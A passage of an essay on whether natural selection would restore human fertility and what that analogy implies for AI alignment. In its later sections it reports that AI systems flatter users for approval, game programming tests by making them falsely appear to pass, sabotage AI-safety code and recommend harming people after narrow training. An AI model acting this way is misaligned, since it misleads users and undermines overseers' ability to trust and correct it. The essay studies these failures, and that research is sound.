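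Still broader standards would count descendants of any kind, or anything that copies itself. Cannell said he was increasingly aligned with these standards, and that biology was giving way to a wider evolution of information. A reader replied that if "DNA" is defined vaguely enough, almost any future will count as a success. The discussion also covered whether it was a catastrophe for evolution when bacteria first filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago. One answer was that it was, because it wiped out most of the lineages then alive. Another was that it was hardly a catastrophe if greater diversity and complexity followed. Both answers are reasonable, but only the first is about the genes of the lineages that died.

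The table applies three of these standards to the futures in the argument.

| Future | DNA molecules | Genetic information in any medium | Descendants of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low birth rates | Dwindle | Dwindles | Dwindle |
| Heavily edited embryos | Nearly all kept | Nearly all kept | Kept |
| A new molecule with the same sequence | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| New machinery with new instructions | Lost | Lost | Kept |
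| Uploads with no record of genes | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Uploads that also simulate people from their genomes | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Extinction | Lost | Lost | Lost |

If gene propagation means copying DNA molecules, a popular replacement for DNA would be enough for the argument to hold. If it means copying genetic information, the replacement would also have to discard the old sequence. If it means leaving descendants of any kind, only low birth rates and extinction threaten it, not uploading or DNA replacement.

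Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify whether the machinery in their treatment would carry the old sequence or new instructions. Few parents would think to ask, but by the standard that fits biology best, the answer determines whether the treatment would end gene propagation or leave it untouched.

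## Whether selection would restore the link

Anyone who predicts that people will stop copying their genes has to explain why selection wouldn't prevent it. Couples differ in how many children they have, and some of the difference runs in families. Those who have large families despite contraception, careers and expensive schooling will leave the most descendants, so whatever led them to have so many children should spread. A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* called natural selection "error correcting", and expected people either to become less intelligent again or to start loving children more than sex. In the post itself, Cannell similarly argued that if people's other drives had begun to fail too often, genes that make people consciously pursue fitness would have become more common.

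In Ada's village, contraception ended selection on the sex drive, but it would have started selection on the wish for children. Suppose three women there are equally keen on sex but differ in how much they want children, scored 1, 2 and 3. Without contraception, each woman raised four children regardless of how much she wanted them. With it, they raise one, two and three respectively. The covariance between the wish for children and the number of children has risen from 0 to ⅔, so selection now favours wanting children.

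### Working out the size of the effect

In a hypothetical group of 25 women, seven have no children, four have one, eight have two, four have three and two have four. They have 40 children in total, an average of 1.6 each. If each child were asked how many children their mother had, four would answer one, sixteen would answer two, twelve would answer three and eight would answer four, an average of 104 / 40 = 2.6. The average child's mother therefore has one more child than the average woman, because women with large families produce more of the next generation and childless women produce none of it.

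That gap always equals the variance in the number of children divided by the mean, and here both are 1.6. The children inherit only part of it. If *h*² is the heritability (counting only genetic effects that add up from one allele to the next), then

gain per generation = *h*² × variance / mean

Animal breeders use this formula, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much more milk the next generation of cows will give. The heritability times the variance is the additive genetic variance, so this is also Fisher's theorem with children as the measure of fitness. With a heritability of 0.2, the gain is 0.2 × 1.6 / 1.6 = 0.2 children per generation, so the average goes from 1.6 to 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, passing the replacement level of 2.1 in the third generation. With a heritability of 0.05, reaching 2.1 takes ten generations, or about three hundred years.

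The population shrinks in the meantime. The table includes a case that starts from South Korea's fertility rate of 0.8. Throughout the table, the variance equals the mean.

| Children per woman at the start | Heritability | Generations to reach 2.1 | Smallest generation, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 2 to 3 | 62 percent |
| 1.6 | 0.05 | 10 | 24 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 to 7 | 4 percent |
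| 0.8 | 0.05 | 26 | 1 in 60,000 |

If the last row applied to the whole world, about 130,000 people would be left when the recovery began, which is roughly the average population of a great ape species.

The formula is sound, but the forecast built on it depends on several assumptions. It treats men and women alike and ignores differences in the age at which people have children. It assumes that the same alleles keep raising fertility by the same amount throughout the recovery. Most importantly, it assumes that nothing else changes during that time, including housing, schooling, contraception and ideas about how large a family should be.

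### How heritable is family size?

Ronald Fisher made the first well-known estimate of the heritability of family size in 1930. He found that women had, on average, 0.21 more children for each extra child their mothers had. A mother supplies only half of her daughter's genes, so Fisher roughly doubled the figure and arrived at a heritability of 0.4. His method counts everything that daughters get from their mothers as genetic, including being raised to see four children as normal.

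Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes from those of a shared upbringing. Identical twins share all their alleles and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, but both kinds grow up together. If family size correlated at 0.30 between identical twins and 0.20 between fraternal twins, the difference of 0.10 would reflect half the genetic variation, so heritability would be twice that, or 0.20. This estimate is too high to the extent that identical twins copy each other's decisions more than fraternal twins do.

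Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen applied the method to Danish twins in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (1999). Among women born from 1870 onwards, the heritability of fertility rose from near zero to as high as 0.4 to 0.5 for those who had their children while Danish birth rates were falling. It was still considerable among Danes born between 1953 and 1964. Collins and Page review this and other twin and family studies in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2018), and put most modern estimates between 0.2 and 0.4.

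The rise in heritability in Denmark is what we should expect from the example of Ada's village. A woman's inherited liking for babies made little difference to how many she had while births mostly followed from marriage, but it began to matter once she could choose. But heritability rose from almost nothing to nearly a half within forty years, so it can presumably fall again. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link between the family sizes of parents and children, which reflects upbringing as well as genes, weakened by half between women born in the late 1920s and women born in the 1960s. The same study notes that most research elsewhere has found a stable or growing link.

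Estimates from DNA are lower. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, checked whether unrelated women in Britain and the Netherlands who had more similar genomes also had more similar numbers of children. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10 percent of the variation. This method misses rare variants, so the true figure is probably higher.

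A second paper by Tropf's group, *Hidden heritability due to heterogeneity across seven populations* (2017), is more damaging to the forecast. It pooled data on 35,062 people from several countries and periods, and compared the genetic influence across the whole pool with the influence within each population. Pooling made no difference for height, but up to 75 percent of the genetic influence on number of children disappeared. Simulations suggested that this was mainly because the same alleles had different effects under different conditions, or appeared to because the surveys differed, rather than because the populations carried different alleles. An allele that leads people to have a third child in one time and place may therefore have no effect in another.

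That matters because selection has to act in the same direction for generations. If only a quarter of a heritability of 0.1 carried over to new conditions, fertility would rise by 0.025 children per generation and take twenty generations to return from 1.6 to 2.1. The argument depends on how much carries over from one generation to the next in a single country, which nobody has measured.

### What the genes have done so far

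Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) compared the genomes of 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places where a variant was associated with how many children people had, or with having none. According to the review *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, these places are also associated with puberty, age at first birth, sex hormones, endometriosis and menopause. So some of what selection now favours may be ordinary reproductive health, which helps people have the children they already want.

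The best-known measurement of the pace comes from *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), in which Augustine Kong and colleagues studied Icelanders using a *polygenic score*, a sum over many genetic variants that each predict slightly more or less schooling. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Someone with the average score for 1910 would have ranked at about the 53rd percentile among those born in 1990.

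The score only loosely predicts years at school, and it does so partly because parents who carry the variants also bring up their children differently. It doesn't measure intelligence and can't be used to compare one people with another. The link with family size also remained when the researchers compared people with equal schooling, so selection is not simply acting on education. Kong's group thought the full genetic tendency might be changing two or three times as fast as the score, which would still be slow. In the same eighty years, the time Icelanders spent in education rose enormously, because changes in society far outweighed any effect of selection.

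British data show a similar pace. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* covers 33 polygenic scores in about 410,000 people, and several shifted by around 5 percent of a standard deviation over thirty years of births. Some of that shift could be due to emigration, or to differences between people who volunteer for a medical database and those who don't.

The direction of selection isn't stable either. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* reports that variants which now predict more schooling became more common over thousands of years, the reverse of the recent Icelandic trend. Selection in the Bronze Age wasn't acting on schooling, so those variants must have spread because of some other effect. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* confirms that the direction there has differed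 even between the sexes. Among people born in the last century, more education went with fewer children for women and more for men.

Selection is therefore acting on modern populations, and quickly by evolutionary standards. But none of these studies has found a genetic increase in the desire for children large enough to show in the birth rate.

### Models of a recovery

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, question demographers' traditional assumption that the fall in birth rates is permanent. They argue that genes have some influence on fertility and that fertility also responds to social and ecological conditions. They don't predict when a recovery would come.

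The United Nations' model lets fertility in low-birth countries drift around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that average with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and generations of thirty years. They project world fertility of 2.21 children per woman in 2095–2100, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method, and a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion. The difference is greatest in places that already have low birth rates. For Europe, they project fertility of 2.46 instead of 1.83. Our earlier calculation accounts for most of that figure, since Europe started at about 1.6 and a rise of 0.3 children per generation adds 0.85 over 85 years.

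So far the forecast has done badly. World fertility has already fallen to the level Collins and Page expected at the end of the century, and fertility has fallen in most of Europe too. A few years are too short to test a theory about generations, but Germany allows a longer test. The rate in West Germany was about 1.45 in 1975. Fifty years of selection at the pace they forecast should have added half a child, but the rate for the whole country in 2024 was about 1.35. Collins and Page could reply that selection has been raising fertility all along but something else has lowered it more. They say in the paper that new technologies or ways of life might delay the recovery. Collins, in *Fertility is going to go up*, adds that if people differ genetically in how they respond to policies or careers, selection will favour those who respond by having more children. That is true, but it doesn't show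 when fertility would recover.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, built a model that includes the downward push on fertility. In the model, people get their preferences from their parents and their lifestyle partly from others. As long as there is no low-fertility lifestyle to copy, birth rates stay high even if many people would prefer fewer children. Once someone introduces such a lifestyle, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. People who still prefer large families then slowly become more common, and fertility recovers. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep arriving, each can undo the recovery from the last, and fertility may stay low indefinitely. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, summarises this condition as lifestyle innovation outpacing natural selection.

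Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) made a simpler objection, which holds even if no new lifestyle ever appears. Suppose a population consists of high-fertility women, who average 1.2 daughters, and low-fertility women, who average 0.33. Eighty percent of the first group's daughters become high-fertility adults, as do 25 percent of the second group's. Each high-fertility woman then leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 high-fertility daughters, slightly less than one. High-fertility daughters of low-fertility women make up only part of the loss, and in the long run the population shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation. Anyone who surveyed it would find that daughters take after their mothers and that one group is well above replacement, and might wrongly conclude that the population was bound to grow.

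They chose those numbers, and with 1.3 daughters instead of 1.2, the population would grow. But they do refute the belief that inheritance makes a recovery inevitable. They also question whether any large group will stay above replacement. In surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, later cohorts of women had fewer children by age thirty, on average, than earlier ones in 46. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but the number has fallen by about a fifth in both groups.

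The economist Robin Hanson raises the same doubt in *How Long Will Population Fall?*. Many people, he writes, including his colleague Bryan Caplan, are sure that selection will soon end the fall, while other forecasters think fertility could first go far below replacement. A delay would mean far fewer gene copies, because at 1.5 children per woman, each additional century before the recovery cuts the population to about a third. *Long-term population projections* also finds that the population's final size depends heavily on the year the rebound begins.

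### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

Some communities pass Arenberg's test easily. Amish couples, who mostly live in rural Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana and avoid much modern technology, have about six children, and around 85 percent of those children join the church as adults. A woman therefore leaves about 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 daughters who stay Amish. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that there were about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and 400,000 in 2024. At that pace, they would number more than eight billion in a little under three hundred years.

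Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel have about 6.4 children per woman, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Most estimates of the share who stay in the community are between 85 and 90 percent. About one in seven Israelis is now ultra-Orthodox.

Nobody has shown that these people have large families because of unusual genes. They learn the practice from parents, teachers and neighbours. This kind of inheritance can spread a practice much faster than the breeder's equation predicts for genetic inheritance, since a child can adopt a whole way of life rather than a fifth of it. Their genes multiply along with the practice, and the copies count the same whether genes or religious teaching caused the births.

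It can also change faster. The Hutterites once averaged more than ten births per married woman and now average roughly half that. The ultra-Orthodox rate was about 7.5 twenty years ago. As families get smaller, keeping children in the community matters more. A community with six children per woman can lose almost two thirds of them and still hold its size, but one with three can lose only a third. A commenter under Cannell's post doubted that any group could stay immune to outside influence without being so rigid that the rest of society would regard it as abusive, especially towards children. So far the Amish have managed it while letting people leave, although those who leave after baptism often lose contact with their families.

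Growth would also change the conditions that made it possible. Four hundred thousand Amish can buy farmland from everyone else and sell them furniture, but they would have to live in some other way long before their population reached eight billion.

### What would spread

Suppose selection does raise the birth rate. What people would want by then depends on which traits did the raising.

The most obvious trait for selection to favor is a stronger wish for children. If nearly everyone wanted four, people could use contraception and still have large families. But the wish would still be a proxy for inclusive fitness. Parents would love their children and want them healthy, and there is no reason to think they would care more about DNA than parents do now. If someone offered their children a safe replacement for DNA, they might accept more eagerly than we would, because they cared more about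 the children. Selection under present conditions would offset the pill's effect on birth rates, but it would not prevent a later invention from separating what people want from inclusive fitness again.

Selection could also favour traits that make contraception fail, such as forgetting to use it. The commenter who called selection error correcting gave the example of men who forget condoms. Forgetfulness would be an advantage only with contraception that people have to remember. An implant that works for several years protects a forgetful woman as well as a careful one, so wider use of implants would end the advantage.

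A third possibility is that selection favours people who are inclined to join or stay in high-fertility cultures. If people who leave the Amish differ genetically from those who stay, each generation of leavers removes some of the alleles for leaving from the community. TekhneMakre thought that selection might attach people to a particular religion in roughly this way, by making them respond strongly to its cues. TekhneMakre also thought the Amish would do even better if they improved the customs by which young people see the outside world and decide whether to return.

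Cannell's own candidate is a conscious concern for one's genes. For that to spread, some people must already have it, it must lead them to have more children than people who merely love children, and it must be heritable. The first condition is doubtful, because even prolific sperm donors and fertility doctors have made little use of their opportunities. TekhneMakre also doubted that selection could build the idea of inclusive fitness into a brain, and thought it more likely to make people receptive to a culture that taught the idea. A religion whose members tried to leave as many descendants as possible, and succeeded, could spread without any new brain circuitry.

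Some biologists instead expect people to become biologically less able to have children. Aitken (2024), in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, distinguishes fertility from *fecundity*, the biological capacity to have children. When most couples want two children, a couple who could have had twelve and a couple who could barely have had two leave the same number, so selection no longer removes alleles that make conception harder. In vitro fertilisation helps to pass those alleles on. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, go further and claim that this can reduce fecundity within a few generations, and that the process has already begun. The mechanism is plausible, but harmful mutations build up slowly, and the fall in birth rates so far has overwhelmingly social causes. If Henneberg and Rühli are right, people would come to depend on clinics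 to reproduce, and would keep passing on their genes only as long as they wanted children and the clinics remained available.

### If technology stood still

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might hide their aims during training, contains a thought experiment that separates how strong selection is from how long it acts. In it, technology stays at its present level while selection acts on humans for a very long time.

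Birth rates would almost certainly recover. A hundred generations would be enough even at the lowest heritability considered above, provided that culture also stabilized. Selection would also favor using the reproductive opportunities that people now ignore. Suppose one person in a million carried an allele that led carriers to have twice as many children as everyone else, through sperm banks, surrogates or very large families. The ratio of carriers to others would double every generation, and the allele would reach half the population in twenty generations, or five to six hundred years, though sperm banks would have more willing donors than they could use long before then.

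It is less clear that the people at the end would be fitness maximisers. In a world where nothing new is ever invented, a man with an overpowering urge to donate sperm reproduces as successfully as a man who donates because he has worked out that it increases his fitness. The urge may even work better, since it takes no effort and can't be argued away. Beth had no advantage over Ada until contraception arrived. Calculation is useful when conditions keep changing in ways that fixed drives aren't adapted to, and a halt to invention removes most of those changes. The thought experiment therefore allows enough time for selection to act, but removes much of the advantage of caring about fitness itself.

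A very long series of new inventions might produce them, if each one wiped out most of the people whose drives it misled and left behind a few who had seen through it. Selection would need many generations to recover after each one.

### Which comes first

In practice, reproductive technology changes faster than selection can respond. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and He Jiankui's edited babies were born in 2018. Those events span 58 years, or about two generations. Even at a heritability of 0.2, selection would have needed longer than that to bring an average of 1.6 children back to replacement, and it would have been adapting people to several different sets of conditions on the way. One reader made this argument in reply to Cannell's post, agreeing that a few handfuls of generations would shift the population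 towards wanting more children but doubting that such timescales still matter.

So the objection is strongest against a slow decline in births. It succeeds if differences in family size are passed on strongly enough, by genes or by culture, if the same traits keep raising fertility, and if new reasons to have fewer children arrive more slowly than people adapt to the old ones. A single community that averaged six children per woman and kept most of them as members would be enough, if for a few centuries nobody stopped it and its members kept choosing large families.

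A technology that ends the copying of DNA altogether is a different case, because everyone who accepts it leaves the gene pool at once. Suppose 999 people in every thousand accept it, and the 8.2 million who refuse have six children per couple. If the children are no more likely to refuse than anybody else was, about 25,000 people will refuse in the next generation, about 74 in the one after that, and then probably nobody. If 85 percent of the children refuse in each generation, the refusers will number eight billion in about two hundred years, assuming that their far more powerful neighbours leave them enough room.

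## What the human case can show about AI systems

Most people in this debate care about the fate of human genes because they might learn something about AI from it. If selection for leaving descendants produced people who want other things, a company that rewards a system for being helpful may end up with a system that pursues something else. The difference might not matter until the system is powerful enough to get what it pursues in ways its makers never saw during training.

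Soares gave the argument its best-known form in his 2022 essay on the sharp left turn. Apes cannot reason about fitness, so they cannot eat in order to increase it. Humans can reason about fitness, but gaining that ability did not change why they eat. Soares likewise expects that an AI system's good behaviour will not keep up with its growing abilities.

In his list from the same year, Yudkowsky points out that farming began late in the rise of modern humans, and that even then people's wants stayed tied to fitness. That tie broke much later, during a burst of new technology that included contraception. If AI follows the same course, a system could behave well through most of its rise, and we could infer little from that about how it would behave at the end.

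Later in 2022 Soares separated two claims that he thought people were confusing. The first, which he hoped was uncontroversial, is that humans do not maximise their fitness. The second is that the future would not be very good if an AI system's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. He reasoned that the best outcome by any one standard is usually extreme, and that standards which give similar results in ordinary cases often give different results in extreme ones. He accepted that evolution can't want anything, but did not find this reassuring, because a powerful AI system might find human wishes just as incoherent and would have no reason to care about them anyway.

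In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the more hopeful argument that AI systems will end up caring somewhat about humans, just as humans ended up caring somewhat about children. They reply that if AI systems care about kindness the way people care about their genes, they will eventually invent things that are to friendliness what birth control and DNA-free children are to fitness. For example, a system that likes grateful users might create simulated users who are grateful for everything. They allow that among many different systems, a few might care slightly about humans and keep some people on a small preserve, while using nearly everything else for something pointless.

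More power could widen such a gap. Suppose a system trained on users' approval ends up wanting approval. At first, an hour spent solving a user's problem earns it 2 units of approval and an hour of flattery earns 1, so it solves problems. Later it becomes five times as good at solving problems and twenty times as good at flattery, so an hour of problem-solving earns 10 units and an hour of flattery earns 20. It then spends all its time on flattery, getting ten times as much approval as it did at first but no longer helping its users.

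If we swap the two rates of improvement, an hour of problem-solving earns 40 units and an hour of flattery earns 5. Users then get twenty times as much help as they did at first, from a system with the same goal. Whether its mistaken goal does any harm depends on which way of satisfying it improves faster. For humans, contraception and in vitro fertilisation have had opposite effects on the number of children people have.

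### The case for optimism

Cannell draws the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", criticising one detail of a design while ignoring how well the whole thing performs. Humans perform extremely well by Cannell's count of gene copies. He thinks a brain that only calculated its own fitness would probably have been a poor design. If the rise of AI went as well for humans as the rise of humans has gone for their genes, the outcome would be better than almost anyone hopes for.

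He does not expect each system to be perfectly aligned either. He compares natural selection to the whole technology industry, which tries many designs and keeps the ones that work, and he compares a person who never has children to a faulty system.

But one person's childlessness cannot end the human species, whereas a powerful AI system might. Companies also run many copies of the same system, so all the copies share any fault it has. Cannell partly accepts this kind of worry, since he thought it dangerous for a single medieval person to gain control of the world.

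Cannell also applies his low standard of success to AI, so only extinction would count as a failure. The small preserve that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would count as a success, because the human species would survive. Most people who hope AI will turn out well hope for a better outcome than that. The human case is less encouraging by TekhneMakre's standard, which compares the result with what was possible.

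Sotala is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that selection favoured changing traits and never fitness itself, so humans had no constant target to keep to. Someone who trains an AI system to classify pictures rewards correct answers throughout. Sotala therefore expects the system to keep to its target better than humans kept to fitness. He expects the same of a system trained only on human values, because it would not have picked up a mixture of competing drives.

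The commenter who had raised the example of smallpox saw a smaller difference. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, trained partly by playing against versions of itself, so a tactic that wins against weak opponents stops working when they learn to answer it, much as thick fur stops being useful when the climate warms. Sotala replied that winning at Go always means holding more territory, while the bacteria in his example faced selection for making a toxin and then selection against it. The commenter doubted that AlphaGo reasons about winning and guessed that it has many habits for different situations. Sotala thought this likely too, but expected consistent rewards to have shaped all those habits in the same direction.

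Go is an unusually favourable case, because the programmers wanted the program to win and could reward winning directly. Nobody knows how to reward human values directly, so companies reward things such as users' ratings and passed tests, and they change the mix over time. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model flattered people excessively. OpenAI said the changes had weakened the reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

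Cannell himself observed in the discussion of his post that reward functions are usually stand-ins for something more complicated, while natural selection doesn't use one. This difference favours the pessimists, because an AI system can earn a reward by merely appearing to have solved a problem, whereas an organism can't spread its genes by appearing to have descendants.

Sotala accepts a weak form of the argument from evolution, that behaviour may drift by some unknown amount. Sotala does not accept the stronger claim that human history shows the drift will be catastrophic by default. Although the weak form isn't enough to be confident of disaster, it justifies caution, because a company about to give a system a great deal of power needs some reason to think the drift will be small.

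### What one example can establish

In the comments under Cannell's post, Byrnes separated four claims about a system whose training rewards some result:

1. The system will not necessarily want that result.
2. The system cannot possibly want that result.
3. If nobody takes special precautions, the system will fail catastrophically to produce the result, with a probability that Byrnes left blank.
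4. If the system wants something close to the result, it will produce a lot of the result.

Byrnes thought everyone accepted that a system need not want what its training rewarded. A more specific version of the claim is that this can happen even if the system fully understands the result and knows how its training worked, as it does with humans who have studied biology.

Cannell objected that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin did want fitness, as far as anyone could before Hamilton defined it. This is mostly a dispute over how closely a person's wants have to match fitness to count as wanting it. If we accept Cannell's loose standard, the example gives us no reason to expect a closer match from an AI system.

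Almost nobody believes that a system *cannot* want what its training rewards. Byrnes could think of only one person who does, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Byrnes thought that among billions of people there must be at least one who understands inclusive fitness and wants to maximise it.

The main disagreement is over how likely catastrophic failure is. Byrnes guessed that Soares would put the chance at 90 percent or more. Byrnes refused to give a general figure because the chance depends on how the system learns. For the kind of AI he expected, which is not much like either evolution or a language model trained on human feedback, he said perhaps 50 percent. He thought that humans had clearly done better than catastrophic failure so far, but that this could change.

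Byrnes again said that whether a near miss is good enough depends on the details. In the example of approval and flattery, the same near miss led either to twenty times as much help or to none. He thought a near miss would fail badly in many cases, especially if the system could invent new technology and reshape the world. Cannell mostly agreed that it depends on the details, but said his post was about one observation, that evolution does not seem to have had trouble with alignment.

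The human case proves that a system can fail to want what its training rewarded, but a single example provides very little evidence about how often that leads to disaster. Byrnes concluded that evolution is mainly useful for arguing with people who think that this kind of training cannot go wrong. That seems right, so both Soares's pessimism and Cannell's optimism need other evidence.

### How training differs from selection

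Pope thinks we should not use evolution to predict AI at all. He imagines a car maker whose cars sometimes explode because the insane clowns who run the company fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers could learn nothing from those explosions about the safety of their own cars. Whether evolution is an equally poor guide to AI depends on how its process differs from training, and on what each difference explains.

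Selection changes genomes, which help to build brains, including the circuits that make some experiences rewarding. The brain then learns from those experiences. Pope estimates that a brain making two small adjustments per second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion of them before selection takes one step. Most of what a brain has learned is lost when the person dies, but Pope calculates that even if culture preserved only one part in ten thousand, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

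AI companies, by contrast, adjust a system's internal numbers directly, and use most of their computing power on one large training run instead of billions of small ones whose results they then delete. Pope therefore doesn't think there is a huge amount of wasted learning that a system could suddenly start using. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, either by helping with AI research or by gathering its own training data. He thinks the second route is riskier, because a system that keeps choosing what to learn from might drift away from human values.

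Pope's argument weakens the case for a *sudden* jump in ability, but a gap between wants and results can appear without one. Ada stopped maximising her fitness when contraception reached the village, even though she had not become any cleverer. A system whose abilities grew smoothly could still reach a point where it had a better way to get approval than helping people.

Direct adjustment does help the optimists in another way. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that genes could more easily connect a reward to the taste buds than to a complicated concept such as nutrition. A language model learns from a vast amount of text before anyone rewards it for good behaviour, and by then it has some grasp of nutrition, honesty and kindness. Its trainers therefore don't have to rely on a proxy as simple as taste. But a system can understand what its trainers want without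 wanting it, just as a biologist can understand inclusive fitness without wanting children.

Pope also rejects the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. People learn throughout their lives, so he regards a modern person as the product of a new training run in new conditions. That fits someone who grew up in a city with contraception, but it fits less well for a woman who was already thirty when the pill went on sale in 1960. Her wants had formed without it, and she could start using it within a week. She was still learning, but she could use the pill to pursue a goal she already had.

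He thinks how a person's values develop within one lifetime is a better guide to AI than how evolution shaped the species, though he adds in a footnote that this is a very low bar. Byrnes and Cannell agreed that training an AI system is much more like learning in a brain than like natural selection.

The difference that most helps the optimists is that people can supervise AI training. Natural selection doesn't correct a brain while it is learning something that will lower fitness, and it could not prepare anyone for contraception before contraception existed. A trainer could give a simulated Ada a simulated pill, see that she has fewer children, and change her training before the real pill arrives.

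This works only if the trainer thinks of the pill, Ada behaves in the simulation as she would in the village, and the trainer is willing to hold her back if she fails. Researchers can't fully simulate a world in which the system already has great power, which is where Soares expects the trouble. Supervision therefore gives companies a chance that natural selection never had, but they may not use it well.

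Pope expected existing safety methods to keep working as AI advances. He listed eight ways of making systems behave well and eleven recent technical advances, and predicted that the method and the advance would not interfere disastrously with each other in any of the 88 pairs. He made an exception for methods that depend on the details of a system's internal structure. He thought it very important to test such pairs instead of relying on his prediction.

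### What happens when people train AI systems

Experiments can show what a reward does to a system. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and an algorithm changes the system according to the rewards it gets. In one of the simplest algorithms, called REINFORCE, each change is

change = learning rate × reward × direction

where the direction is whichever adjustment makes the action just taken more likely. One commenter under Sotala's essay pointed out that the reward only determines how large the change is. If two different goals would lead to the same actions all through training, the reward cannot favour one of them over the other.

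Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The commenter saw this as a sign of consistency, because the mouse kept doing what it had done in training. The mouse was consistent, but it failed to get the cheese, and its trainers could not have told from its perfect training record whether it was aiming for the cheese or the corner.

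The mouse was too simple to know what anybody wanted. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much more capable system, a language model. They gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in one version by training it on documents that described the methods. They then rewarded it for passing tests on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew it could cheat on. One method was to make the program quit early with a signal that normally means success, so that it seemed to have passed every test.

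The model learned to cheat, which the tests rewarded even though no one would want it from a programmer. At about the same time, it started behaving badly in ways the researchers had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code for an AI safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

They then changed one line of the instructions the model saw during training to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The tests rewarded the same tricks in both cases, so what the model learned from them apparently depended on whether cheating counted as wrongdoing.

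Ordinary safety training only partly worked. After the researchers rewarded good behaviour in conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked alone on longer tasks. More varied safety training worked, as did preventing the cheating. The results support both Pope's point that trainers can find and correct a fault and Soares's concern that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations.

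Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Emergent Misalignment*, using examples instead of rewards. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws for a user without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned, and some recommended harming or enslaving people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

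Neither result closely matches the story about evolution. Humans kept wanting things that used to lead to descendants, whereas these models picked up a broad tendency from narrow training, and that tendency varied with the apparent reason for the behaviour they were trained on. The history of contraception gives no basis for predicting this.

These experiments deserve more weight than the analogy because they use the kind of system people are worried about. The researchers knew what they were rewarding or teaching, while writers on evolution still disagree about whether selection has a target. The researchers could also repeat the training with one thing changed and compare the results, which no one can do with human evolution because it happened only once.

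But the percentages from these experiments are not estimates of how often ordinary training goes wrong, because MacDiarmid's group gave its models ways to cheat and chose tasks that were open to cheating, and Betley's group deliberately chose harmful examples. None of these models had the power to reshape the world to suit its goals, so the experiments can't fill in Byrnes's blank for a system that has that power.
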